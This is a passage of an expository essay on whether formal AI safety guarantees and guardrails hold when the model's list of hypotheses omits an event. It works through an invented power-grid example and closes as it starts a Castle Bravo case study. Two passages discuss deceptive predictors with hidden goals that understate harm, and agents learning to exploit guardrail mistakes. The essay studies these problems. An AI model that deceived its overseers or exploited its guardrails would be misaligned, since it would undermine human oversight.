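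The player starts with equal probability on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden strings, so the true string is always among the theories considered. The theorem's 95% guarantee requires *α* to be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. Once *α* is above one in 1,024, the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates in the simulation were high enough more often than the theorem requires, but for large *α* they usually understated the danger of arms with a 50% chance of exploding. Even with only about a thousand theories, any *α* small enough to come with a guarantee blocks almost everything.

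The experiment measures how much is lost through caution when the true theory is one of the 1,024 considered, but doesn't test what happens when it is missing. An arm wired to explode on its third pull, regardless of the reward, would match none of those theories, and changing *α* would not add one that it matched.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports more recent tests on language-model agents, in which relying more on a world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. Letting the predictions constrain the agent sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also reduce the number of completed tasks, and it made the agents much more expensive to run.

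### When every theory on the list is wrong

Suppose the grid developers have just two theories about storms, one in which the line trips once in a thousand storms and one in which it trips once in two hundred. The true rate is one in a hundred, so both are wrong. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback: the posterior settles on the theory closest to the truth in relative entropy. This is a measure of how much worse a theory predicts than the truth does, on average. If *p*(*x*) is the true probability of outcome *x* and *q*(*x*) is the theory's, the relative entropy is

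*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) · ln(*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*))

with the sum taken over all outcomes. For the theory with a rate of one in two hundred, this gives

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.005) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 0.0019

For a rate of one in a thousand, the result is about 0.0141. The posterior therefore converges, as predicted, on the theory that the line trips in one storm out of two hundred. That is half the true rate, so a harm bound based on this posterior is too low. The closest theory best predicts the record as a whole, but it can still understate the danger.

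If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories that are biased by the same amount in opposite directions. If one theory gives heads a 60% chance and the other gives it 40%, then after 10,000 tosses the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, which is enough to favour one theory by odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one. The favoured theory will keep switching for as long as the tosses continue.

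Both of these failures involve theories that get the size of a probability wrong. A missing event is worse. Suppose a new sensor can detect a "sag", the half-power state of the line with the corroded joint. Sags really happen in one storm out of a thousand. Both theories were written with only trips in mind, and they give a sag probability zero. The relative entropy of each theory now includes the term

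0.001 · ln(0.001/0)

which is infinite. Neither theory is closer to the truth than the other, so the fallback has nothing to choose between. A thousand further theories wouldn't help if they all ruled out sags as well.

Nothing looks wrong before the first sag. The posterior moves towards the better of the two trip rates, and the estimated probability of harm from a sag is zero under both theories, so its maximum is also zero. When a sag occurs, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, as it did for the reading of 630 megawatts. Bengio and colleagues treat the posterior as undefined here, and a guardrail that needs a posterior cannot function without one.

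But somebody will at least notice an undefined posterior. Without the new sensor, the record would show each sag as "line holds", an outcome both theories allow. The relative entropies would be finite and the posterior well defined, so the system would keep producing bounds while sags caused blackouts.

Realizability is a weaker requirement than it seems, because a theory counts as true if it gives the right probabilities for the readings and for harm, even if it doesn't include batteries or joints. For example, it could assign a probability of one in fifty thousand to a blackout on a calm day when the line holds, if that were the right figure. But the general theorem requires the true theory to be exactly right about every sequence of readings into the indefinite future, including how that probability changes as more households buy batteries.

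### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed unforeseen failures more directly by designing an agent to avoid bad outcomes its designers cannot list. The agent keeps a posterior over a countable class of world models. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined posterior probability reaches *β*, then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. An agent with *β* = 0.95 is called "95% pessimistic".

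Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so it also has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor choose the action if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every available action has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, but they do not bound how long this takes.

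The safety theorem concerns any event *E* that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever brings *E* about for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − *β*) / *w*(*μ*_E)

where *μ*_E is a particular world model and *w*(*μ*_E) is its prior probability. The designers don't have to describe *E* or even think of it.

The model *μ*_E is identical to the true world *μ* until *E* happens, after which all rewards in *μ*_E are zero. Until then, both models give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes, so no evidence can shift belief from one to the other. The true world probably keeps a reasonable share of the posterior, by the same kind of argument as in the share-price example, and *μ*_E keeps a fixed proportion of that share. If *β* is close enough to 1, the agent always includes *μ*_E among the models it considers. Causing *E* then has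 a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or calls the mentor.

The proof works only if the twin is in the model class, which is why Cohen and Hutter require that some model in the class can "detect" the event. Their class contains every world model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and they assume that a program can check for *E* within slightly tighter limits. A program for the twin can then simulate the true world and check for *E* at every step while staying within the class's limits. If no model in the class can detect *E*, the twin has a prior of zero, the formula divides by zero, and the agent has no reason to avoid *E*. The true world has to be in the class too, so the theorem still requires realizability.

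This clever result covers some failures that nobody has imagined. Suppose the grid controller could order all 40,000 batteries to charge in the same second, but nobody had ever done so. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably never be the first to do it, even if no engineer had considered the possibility.

The theorem would not help on the day of the faulty update. It defines an event as a set of histories, each consisting of the agent's past actions, observations and rewards and ending with its latest action. When the controller shuts down the gas plant at noon that day, its records look exactly as they do on an ordinary day, so no event in this sense can include that shutdown and exclude all the ordinary ones. The controller has also shut down the plant at noon many times before, so the action is not unprecedented. The theorem restrains the agent from doing unprecedented things,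 but here someone else did something unprecedented to the grid.

A fixed value of *β* doesn't cover every event either. If the twin's prior is one in a million and the designers want 99% confidence, 1 − *β* can be at most one in a hundred million, and events that take longer to describe will usually need a *β* even closer to 1. An agent that avoided all unprecedented events would never act, because every action is unprecedented if its circumstances are described in enough detail.

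### Putting every computable theory on the list

The obvious response to the realizability problem is to make the list of models as long as possible. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the realizability assumption becomes "innocuous" if the class contains essentially every model that a computer program can express. Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of machine learning, proposed the idea in 1964. In his scheme, a theory whose shortest program is *K* bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so simpler theories get more weight and every computable theory gets some.

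Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this "formally solved" the problem of new hypotheses, because the class already contains every reasonable one. Any finite sequence of readings has positive probability because some program prints it, and that includes sequences with a sag or a peak of 630 megawatts. Programs can also have hidden parts, so some simulate tens of thousands of batteries with faulty software even if they output only a demand reading. If the true world is computable and takes *K* bits to state, the expected sum of the squared errors in the system's predictions, over all time, is at most about 0.69 · *K*. If the true world is not computable, the system still predicts nearly as well as any computable method that does well there.

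No computer can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly. A program can approximate them from below, but it can never establish how close it has come. Any working system has to use a smaller class of models, so a theory can again be missing. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that one can add a new theory later with the prior it would have had all along, but this helps only once somebody has thought of the theory. The practical approximation they favour, context tree weighting, averages over every model that predicts the next symbol from a limited number of recent ones. Such a model cannot use earlier evidence, such as signs that a joint had begun to corrode.

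The harm bound would cause trouble even on an infinitely fast computer, because a class this rich contains too many theories that predict disaster. Suppose the true theory takes *K* bits to state, and a variant takes *k* more bits to add that one untried action leads to disaster. The two agree on everything else, so the data so far cannot separate them, and the variant's posterior is always about 2⁻ᵏ times that of the true theory. *α* has to be below *δ* · 2⁻ᴷ to be sure of keeping the true theory in the plausible set. So even when the posterior of the true theory has risen to nearly 1, the variant stays in the set whenever *k* is no larger than *K*. The guardrail must therefore account for any disaster that is simpler to state than the true theory of the grid. Almost any untried action will have a variant that predicts such a disaster, so the guardrail will block the action.

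A mentor can partly solve this problem by taking the action and showing that nothing terrible follows. Cohen and Hutter also suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision, then using the posterior at the end as the new prior. The true theory might then begin with a prior of a half instead of 2⁻ᴷ, which would allow a much larger *α*. That would remove most of the absurd theories from consideration, but also any real danger that needs a long description and has not yet appeared.

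The choice of programming language also matters, since a disaster may be short to state in one language and long in another. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that this makes little difference once there are enough data, but data from ordinary operation never distinguish the true theory from a variant in which an untried action is disastrous. Until someone takes that action, the relative weight of the two theories depends on the language, and guardrails are meant for such cases.

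A universal class contains every computable theory of a given stream of symbols, but somebody has to choose the symbols, and unlimited computing power would not remove that difficulty. In Rathmanner and Hutter's discussion of ravens, each observation says whether an object is a raven and whether it is black, which makes four symbols, so no program in the class outputs "sick raven". Cohen and Hutter likewise start from finite sets of actions, observations and rewards. If the grid's readings do not include whether a hospital in the next region has lost power, the universal mixture assigns no probability to that event. The previous section's argument that a model's probabilities put no limit on what happens outside its sample space therefore applies to the universal mixture too.

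Bengio and colleagues' approach is slightly less limited, because each theory gives a probability of harm as well as of the readings, and the data need not reveal whether harm occurred. They consider two theories that agree on all readings so far, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. While the recording equipment works, the data favour neither. With a small enough *α*, both probably stay in the plausible set, and the system can avoid tampering with the equipment if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful. This protection depends on the list including a theory of actual harm, and the data can't correct that theory's errors about harms they don't record.

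### Circularity and open problems

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note posted online in 2026, describes the theorem as genuine and the paper as honest about its assumptions, but argues that the harm bound is circular. Confirming realizability would require checking that the class contains a theory that models the world correctly in every respect relevant to harm. For a system used in open-ended settings, according to the note, this amounts to checking that the system's world model is adequate, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

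The charge goes a bit too far. The theorem doesn't require a developer to identify the true theory, and it is easier to show that the truth is one of a million theories than to show which one it is. A developer who can't decide between two trip rates can include both and use the data to judge between them. The note also claims that there is no fallback when realizability fails, but there is one for independent data, although the storm example shows that it does not preserve the harm bound. The note is right on its main point, that the theorem assumes the list is complete and the evidence for this has to come from elsewhere.

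Bengio and colleagues end with six open problems, the fourth of which is directly relevant here. A complete theory of the world is too large to compute with, so they would like bounds that need only partial explanations, similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such bounds might remove the need for a single theory that gets everything right, but someone or something would still have to think of the battery scenario. The other problems are how to limit overcaution, estimate the posteriors, search quickly for a cautious theory, turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something with a probability, and allow for errors in the neural networks that would do all this in practice, including mistakes in the guardrail that an agent could learn to exploit.

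Bengio has since moved to a different kind of guarantee. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Scientist AI" that assigns probabilities to statements in natural language and can act as a guardrail for other systems. This removes one of the obstacles in the grid example, because the system could represent the statement "a firmware fault made all the batteries charge at once" without an engineer adding a variable. But the system also has to include that statement in its reasoning and give it a sensible probability. When it reasons at length, it samples a small number of possible explanations, and the battery fault may not be among them.

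The paper's theorem limits the probability that training produces a deceptive predictor, meaning one that understates harm in a coordinated way across many questions, as a predictor with a hidden goal might. It compares the predictor with the ideal Bayesian posterior, given the prior and the training data, and not with the actual world. If that posterior gives the battery fault a negligible probability, a predictor that matches it exactly counts as safe. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be mistaken if the class of models is wrong, and that whether it accounts for the relevant hazards is a question "not settled by our theorems". The new guarantee thus avoids the question of realizability rather than relaxing the assumption. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to build the system, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does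 not cover one-off honest mistakes, which would include overlooking the batteries.

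## Sets of probabilities and open-world models

Bengio and colleagues' harm bound holds only if one of the theories on the list is exactly right. Another approach is to use theories that specify less. A model can leave some probabilities or the number of objects in the world unspecified and still be true of a grid that nobody could describe in full. Whether this helps with an event missing from the model's ontology depends on what the model leaves unspecified.

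### Possibilities without weights

The simplest method is nondeterminism, where the verifier assumes the worst about anything to which the model assigns no probability. In the model with eight kinds of day, the bound was 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000. Suppose the developers stop trusting the trip rate and assume only that the line may trip in a storm. In the worst case the line trips in every storm, so the last factor becomes 1 and the bound rises to one in a thousand. If they also stop trusting the frequency of storms, the bound rises to one in ten. If they stop trusting the frequency of high demand as well, it reaches 1 and the certificate rules nothing out. With any method that leaves room for the unknown, the bound moves closer to 1 as that room grows.

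Developers can limit the damage by giving a range for each probability. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão et al., 2023) surveys such models. In one of its examples, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so the first can't be lower than 0.6. One can picture a game in which the controller chooses an action and an opponent then chooses the least favourable distribution that the ranges allow. A computer can efficiently find the best strategy against this opponent if the opponent's choice in one situation does not restrict its choices in others, a condition called rectangularity.

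Badings and colleagues also describe models that consist of several alternative environments, which may differ in what events are possible. For example, the line could trip in calm weather in one environment but not in another. This protects the developers if one environment wrongly gives an event probability zero. But all the environments share the same states and actions, so if there is no state for faulty batteries, none of them includes the battery fault.

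The earlier allowance for any jump in demand of up to 250 megawatts per second was also nondeterminism. Nondeterminism can cover causes that a model leaves out, if the model includes their effects. It would not have covered the corroded joint, because the model had no variable for how much power the line could carry.

### Ambiguity sets

Statisticians often start from a best-guess distribution *P* and consider an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution close to *P*. The verifier takes the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set. The definition of "close" determines whether the set can include distributions that give positive probability to an event with probability zero under *P*.

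One option is to include every distribution *Q* whose relative entropy from *P* is at most some radius *r*, with *Q* in the role of the truth and *P* in the role of the theory. As with the sags that both storm theories ruled out, the relative entropy is infinite if *Q* allows an outcome that has probability zero under *P*, so no radius is large enough to include such a *Q*. (Swapping the two roles removes this barrier, but then it is a different set.)

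Contamination works differently. It assumes that *P* is right except for a fraction *η* of the time, when any distribution *R* over the same outcomes may apply. The highest probability of an event *E* is then

(1 − *η*) · *P*(*E*) + *η*

which is at least *η* even if *P*(*E*) is zero. A third option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability between outcomes. The cost is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, so someone has to decide how far apart the outcomes are.

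Suppose a sensor distinguishes three conditions of the line during a storm. According to *P*, the line holds with probability 99.9%, trips with probability 0.1% and never sags to half power. For the Wasserstein distance, let the distance between conditions be the difference in the share of capacity lost, so that a sag lies halfway between holding and tripping. With each set's size at 0.01, the highest probabilities are:

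| Set around *P* | Sag | Trip |
|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.8% |
| Contamination | 1% | 1.1% |
| Wasserstein distance | 2% | 1.1% |

The three sizes are in different units, so the zero matters more than the differences between the other figures. A relative-entropy radius of 7 is large enough to allow a trip in every storm, but no radius allows a single sag. The other two sets allow sags because "sag" is in the sample space, but they give no probability to the battery fault, which is outside it.

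The contamination formula has the same form as the earlier limit on total risk, (1 − *u*)*ε* + *u*. In that limit, the second distribution covered new outcomes, while *R* covers only listed ones. Developers could also let *η* account for unlisted events, but they would need evidence about those events to choose its value.

Philosophers use similar sets to represent a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a "credal committee". Each member has a complete probability distribution, and the range of their opinions represents the person's uncertainty. This resembles Bengio and colleagues' committee, but the members have no weights. A credal set is a closed, convex set of distributions, meaning that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Peter Walley, who also devised a model for categories not yet seen, developed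 a general theory of such sets. Credal sets still depend on a form of realizability. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains that when a credal set represents uncertainty about real data, the true distribution is usually assumed to lie inside it.

Learning is another difficulty. Suppose the developers apply contamination once, to the distribution over the grid's whole history, with *η* = 0.001. They then observe a record *E*. The highest probability of a blackout tomorrow is

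((1 − *η*) · *P*(blackout and *E*) + *η*) / ((1 − *η*) · *P*(*E*) + *η*)

because *R* might put all its probability on exactly this record followed by a blackout. If *P* gave the record a probability of one in a thousand, the bound is at least 50%. If *P* gave it one in a million, the bound is about 99.9%. A month of daily peak demands, each to the nearest megawatt, is less probable than that even if nothing unusual happened, so a perfectly ordinary month would push the bound almost to 1.

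Contaminating each day separately avoids this. The daily bound then stays just above 0.1%, but past days provide no evidence about what the opponent will do tomorrow, and the bound for a full year is about 31%.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to prove useful guarantees for agents that learn in a world too complex to be among their hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, explains that this is the normal case because an agent cannot hold an exact model of something more complex than itself, and the real world contains the agent as well as everything else. To model its world exactly, a grid controller would have to simulate the software in every battery, the traders who react to its decisions, and itself.

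Gelb shows that a wrong list can cause lasting errors. Suppose someone assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, they give heads on the next toss a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). But the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, they give the same side a probability of about two-thirds, but every toss in the next run gives the other side. The runs double in length, so the mistakes last longer each time.

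A commenter under Gelb's post objected that a learner does not always have to simulate the truth. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart by submitting a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function would return the number of points, and the second would return 1. Another commenter replied that such cases are contrived, and that it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class of hypotheses containing an exact description of the universe. This reply seems right for a power grid.

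In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy proposed that an agent should learn properties of the world instead of a complete model of it. For example, the agent might learn that every other digit in a sequence of zeros and ones is 0. Its hypothesis is then the set of all probability distributions over sequences with that property. This hypothesis is partial. It gives no particular probabilities to the remaining digits, so it can be true even if they come from a process that no computer could simulate. When the agent evaluates a plan, it assumes the worst about whatever the hypothesis leaves open.

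In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) work out what an agent can achieve with partial hypotheses. In each round the agent takes an action, observes an outcome and receives a reward that depends on both. A hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. It is true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken, whatever has happened before. The actual distribution may be a different member of that set every round, and may depend on the agent's past behaviour.

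The guaranteed value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. Let *V* be the highest guaranteed value of any action under a true hypothesis. Over *T* rounds, the agent's regret is

*T* · *V* − expected total reward

The theorems put an upper limit on regret. If that limit grows more slowly than *T*, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least about *V*, even though it wasn't told which hypothesis was true. Several hypotheses can be true at once, in which case this holds for the highest *V* among them.

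Appel and Kosoy use a self-driving car as one example. The car can partly predict how other cars move from physics and common driving habits, but unfamiliar objects can also come within range of its sensors, with probabilities that vary by day and place in complicated ways. A partial hypothesis can describe the physics and leave the rest unspecified.

The class of hypotheses still has to contain a true one. This assumption is much weaker than the one in the previous section, and including the hypothesis that every distribution is possible always satisfies it. But that hypothesis guarantees only that the result will be no worse than the worst possible outcome of the best action. A useful hypothesis has to rule something out, such as jumps in demand above 250 megawatts, and it may be wrong to do so.

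The theory also fixes the possible outcomes and the reward function in advance. The outcomes need not include the battery fault itself if the agent can observe the fault's effects, such as a sudden rise in demand, but harm that the agent cannot observe is still not counted.

For years, nobody knew how to compute good decisions efficiently in this setting. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that regret can be kept to a growth rate of about √*T* in a large class of problems. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which an algorithm can achieve this rate efficiently. In this case, each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome.

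Their learner keeps a region, shaped like a stretched ball, that represents the combinations of actions and outcomes it has learned to expect. It picks the action that looks best under optimistic assumptions and repeats it while averaging the outcomes. If the average strays too far from the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. It needs few enlargements because each at least doubles a measure of the region's size, and between enlargements the rewards stay close to the guaranteed value. The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis, because it learns nothing about possibilities that have not occurred. Kosoy and Pathak's own method had a regret of about *T*^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used their notes to reduce the regret to √*T*. ARIA, which wants one framework for Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, helped fund the work.

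Kosoy and Pathak also prove that small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case. In their efficient case, the outcomes form a ball. Replacing the ball with a simplex makes the problem hard. A simplex is the shape of the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, such as "holds", "sags" and "trips".

A limit on regret is also much weaker than the risk bound a regulator wants. Suppose the controller earns 1 for each day without a blackout and 0 for each day with one, and its regret after *T* days is exactly √*T*. Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, it would have 100 more blackouts than the guaranteed value implies. The average daily shortfall would take a trillion days to fall to one in a million. The learner discovers unexpected dangers by encountering them, so the theory suits problems where a single mistake does little harm.

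Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working infra-Bayesian learner. They tested it on a two-armed slot machine where one arm pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The agent used ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but it did not assign a probability to whether the world was risky and assumed the worst instead.

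When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs, the same rate as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior of 99%. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 1% suffered one in 65% of runs. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The better arm earns 0.4 more per pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

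This experiment shows that a worst-case rule can protect against a very bad prior. It doesn't test a missing event, because both kinds of agent had the trap among their hypotheses. The Bayesian also didn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. The reported losses imply that the trap is triggered on about one pull in a hundred, so a Bayesian that knew which arm gave higher rewards would avoid the trap if it assigned the risky world a probability above about 4%.

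### Unlisted facts and unknown objects

Databases raise the problem of missing information in a simpler form. A probabilistic database lists facts with a probability for each, such as 0.02 for "the inverter at substation 12 is faulty", and usually treats the facts as independent. *Independence in Infinite Probabilistic Databases* (2020) points out that such a database answers questions as if any unlisted fact had probability zero, which is the closed-world assumption again.

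İsmail İlkan Ceylan, Adnan Darwiche and Guy Van den Broeck proposed an open-world version of probabilistic databases in 2016, in which every unlisted fact has some probability between 0 and a fixed limit *λ*. The answer to a question is then a range of probabilities. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) explains that when a question asks only whether certain facts are true, without using "not", setting the probability of every unlisted fact to 0 gives the lower end of the range, and setting them all to *λ* gives the upper end.

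Suppose the developers ask whether any device on the grid is faulty, and 1,000 devices have no entry. With *λ* = 0.001, the upper end is at least

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 5,000 such devices it is over 99%. To keep the contribution of 1,000 unlisted facts below one in a million, *λ* would have to be about one in a billion, and the developers would need a reason to believe that figure. The 2019 paper proposes constraints on the open world to narrow the ranges.

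This method covers facts that the database could express but does not list. The relations, such as "is faulty", and the objects they can apply to are fixed in advance. "The home batteries are faulty" automatically gets a probability of up to *λ*, but only if someone has entered the batteries as objects. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) extends the approach to infinitely many unlisted facts. These cannot all have the same positive probability, since infinitely many independent facts would then be true, so someone has to decide how quickly the probabilities shrink.

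Open-universe models allow for objects that nobody has listed in advance. The best-known language for writing them is BLOG, short for Bayesian Logic, which Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced in 2005. A standard example is tracking aircraft on a radar screen, where the number of aircraft is unknown, an aircraft may produce no blip, and a blip may be a false alarm. The program specifies how likely each number of aircraft is and how aircraft produce blips. Applying Bayes' rule to the observed blips can then reveal an aircraft that nobody listed.

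The grid developers could treat battery manufacturers in the same way. Suppose they know of three, and give the number of others a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of 0.5. The chance that there is at least one unknown manufacturer is then about 39%. If each manufacturer has a one in 10,000 chance of sending out a faulty update on a given day, the expected number of faulty updates rises from 3 to 3.5 per 10,000 days, because the model now gives some probability to faults at companies the developers have never heard of.

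To do this, the developers had to think of battery manufacturers as a type of object and of faulty updates as something manufacturers produce, because BLOG leaves the number of objects open but not their types. A broader type, such as "device that someone can switch on remotely", would also cover car chargers and water heaters, but the developers would have less evidence about how such a varied group behaves.

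### Evidence for "none of these"

Philippe Smets went further and allowed a model to record support for the possibility that its list of outcomes is incomplete. He used Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions, in which evidence can support a set of outcomes without dividing its support among them. Each set receives a "mass", and the masses add up to 1. Shafer gave the empty set, which contains no outcomes, a mass of zero, but Smets allowed it a positive mass, which could represent support for an outcome missing from the list.

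The corroded joint shows how this might work. Suppose the developers list only "holds" and "trips", and two instruments monitor the line. A voltage sensor shows that the line is still connected, which gives "holds" a mass of 0.9 and leaves 0.1 for "either". A power meter shows a large shortfall, which gives "trips" a mass of 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for "either". To combine the readings, one multiplies each mass from the first instrument by each from the second and assigns the product to the outcomes the two sets share:

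- holds: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- trips: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- either: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- no outcome in common: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Dempster's rule discards the 0.72 mass on the empty set and scales up the rest, so "holds" ends up with about 64% and the result no longer shows the conflict. Smets kept that mass on the empty set. His answer is better in this case because the line has sagged, which is neither of the listed outcomes.

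But a broken meter would produce the same conflict, so the mass on the empty set doesn't prove that an outcome is missing. When Smets converted masses into probabilities for decisions, he also removed the empty set's share and scaled up the rest. A risk bound calculated from those probabilities would therefore leave out the chance that the true outcome isn't on the list. The method can show that a list may be incomplete once readings start to contradict each other, but all the grid's instruments agreed on the morning of the faulty update.

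### The dispute over Knightian uncertainty

Many Bayesians regard Knightian uncertainty as ordinary model error. If the developers doubt the trip rate, they can average over several rates, and if they doubt the whole model, they can assign a probability to its being wrong. On this view, refusing to name a number does not avoid the problem, because the developers still have to decide whether to run the controller.

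Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), turned this into a precise challenge. Elga admits that imprecise beliefs are attractive. In his example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems that even someone with unlimited computing power would be wrong to give a very precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

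Imprecise probabilities cause problems when someone has to act on them. *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* describes two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Someone with a single probability for rain will want at least one of them, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But someone whose probabilities range from 10% to 80%, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected value across that range, will refuse both. They expect to lose $5 on A at 80% and $7.50 on B at 10%, so they give up a guaranteed $5. Elga argues that no acceptable rule for acting on imprecise probabilities avoids problems of this kind.

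Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga has not shown that only precise probabilities satisfy the principle behind this argument, and that some imprecise models satisfy a slightly weaker one. Infra-Bayesians can also answer Elga, because their agent chooses a plan for the whole series of bets, and "take both" has the best worst case. Their learning rule also tracks what the plan would have earned if events had gone differently, so the agent has no reason to abandon the plan halfway through. Elga's bets are therefore a good objection to judging each decision separately by its worst case, but a weaker one to imprecise probabilities in general.

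People's decisions also do not necessarily reveal precise beliefs. *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) distinguishes a person's beliefs from the betting odds they would accept, which depend on how they decide to act on those beliefs. Under certain axioms, a person's choices can be described as if they came from a single probability distribution, but that distribution need not be what the person believes.

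People on the other side of the dispute think that some evidence doesn't support a numerical probability. John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921, the year Knight's book appeared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argued that practical judgement cannot give a numerical value to the probability of every argument. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, gave a well-known example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50% likely. Bayesians usually call the preference a mistake, but Kosoy and Pathak note that the worst-case rule follows from its own natural axioms.

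Gelb tries to show that an agent can lose money by relying on precise probabilities. Bob, a Bayesian, gives each of two yes-or-no questions a 50% chance of the answer "yes". Omega, who can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, chooses which question to ask. Bob wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, so each bet looks slightly favourable. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one, which is three quarters of the time, so Bob loses 47.5 cents per round on average. An infra-Bayesian who allows for every way Omega might choose the question refuses to bet.

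According to Gelb, Bob can escape only by assuming a strange causal link between his answers and the truth. That seems too strong, since Bob could instead suppose that Omega predicts his betting habits and chooses questions accordingly, or notice that he loses three rounds out of four. Still, the example shows that a Bayesian can lose money for some time because of one simple assumption about how another agent behaves.

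Bayesians can also object that the boundaries of a set are as arbitrary as a single number. If the trip rate may be as high as one in two hundred, it is hard to see why it couldn't be one in a hundred. The objection is fair, because the bound depends directly on where the set ends. But a limit is often easier to defend than a full set of weights. An engineer might have good evidence that the line trips in at most one storm in fifty, but no basis for choosing among lower rates.

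Sets of probabilities are useful in a safety certificate because the developer and the regulator may have different priors. They would then calculate different averages, but they will get the same worst case if they agree on the range of trip rates. The regulator can check the limits of that range without accepting the developer's guesses about which rates within it are likely.

The choice between a precise probability and a range matters much less for events missing from the model. The proportions of red and black in Ellsberg's second urn are unknown, but everyone knows that it holds nothing else. The battery fault is more like an item in the stranger's bag. One can give the next tube of toothpaste a precise probability or a range, but neither covers a jellyfish, which hardly anyone would have listed in advance.

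## Cases in which an unmodelled event decided the outcome

The battery fault is invented, but real accidents and broken security proofs have had the same kind of cause. People mostly write about such cases because something went wrong, so a collection of them proves that models leave out events that matter but can't be used to estimate how often this happens. That estimate would also require counting the models whose omissions never mattered. Nuclear power is the only field here with operating records long enough for even a rough count.

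One also has to find out what the model contained, which can be hard. The best-known example may not be an omission at all.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, the designers predicted a yield of 6 megatons and thought it would fall between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout drifted over inhabited islands and exposed about 665 residents to excessive radiation.

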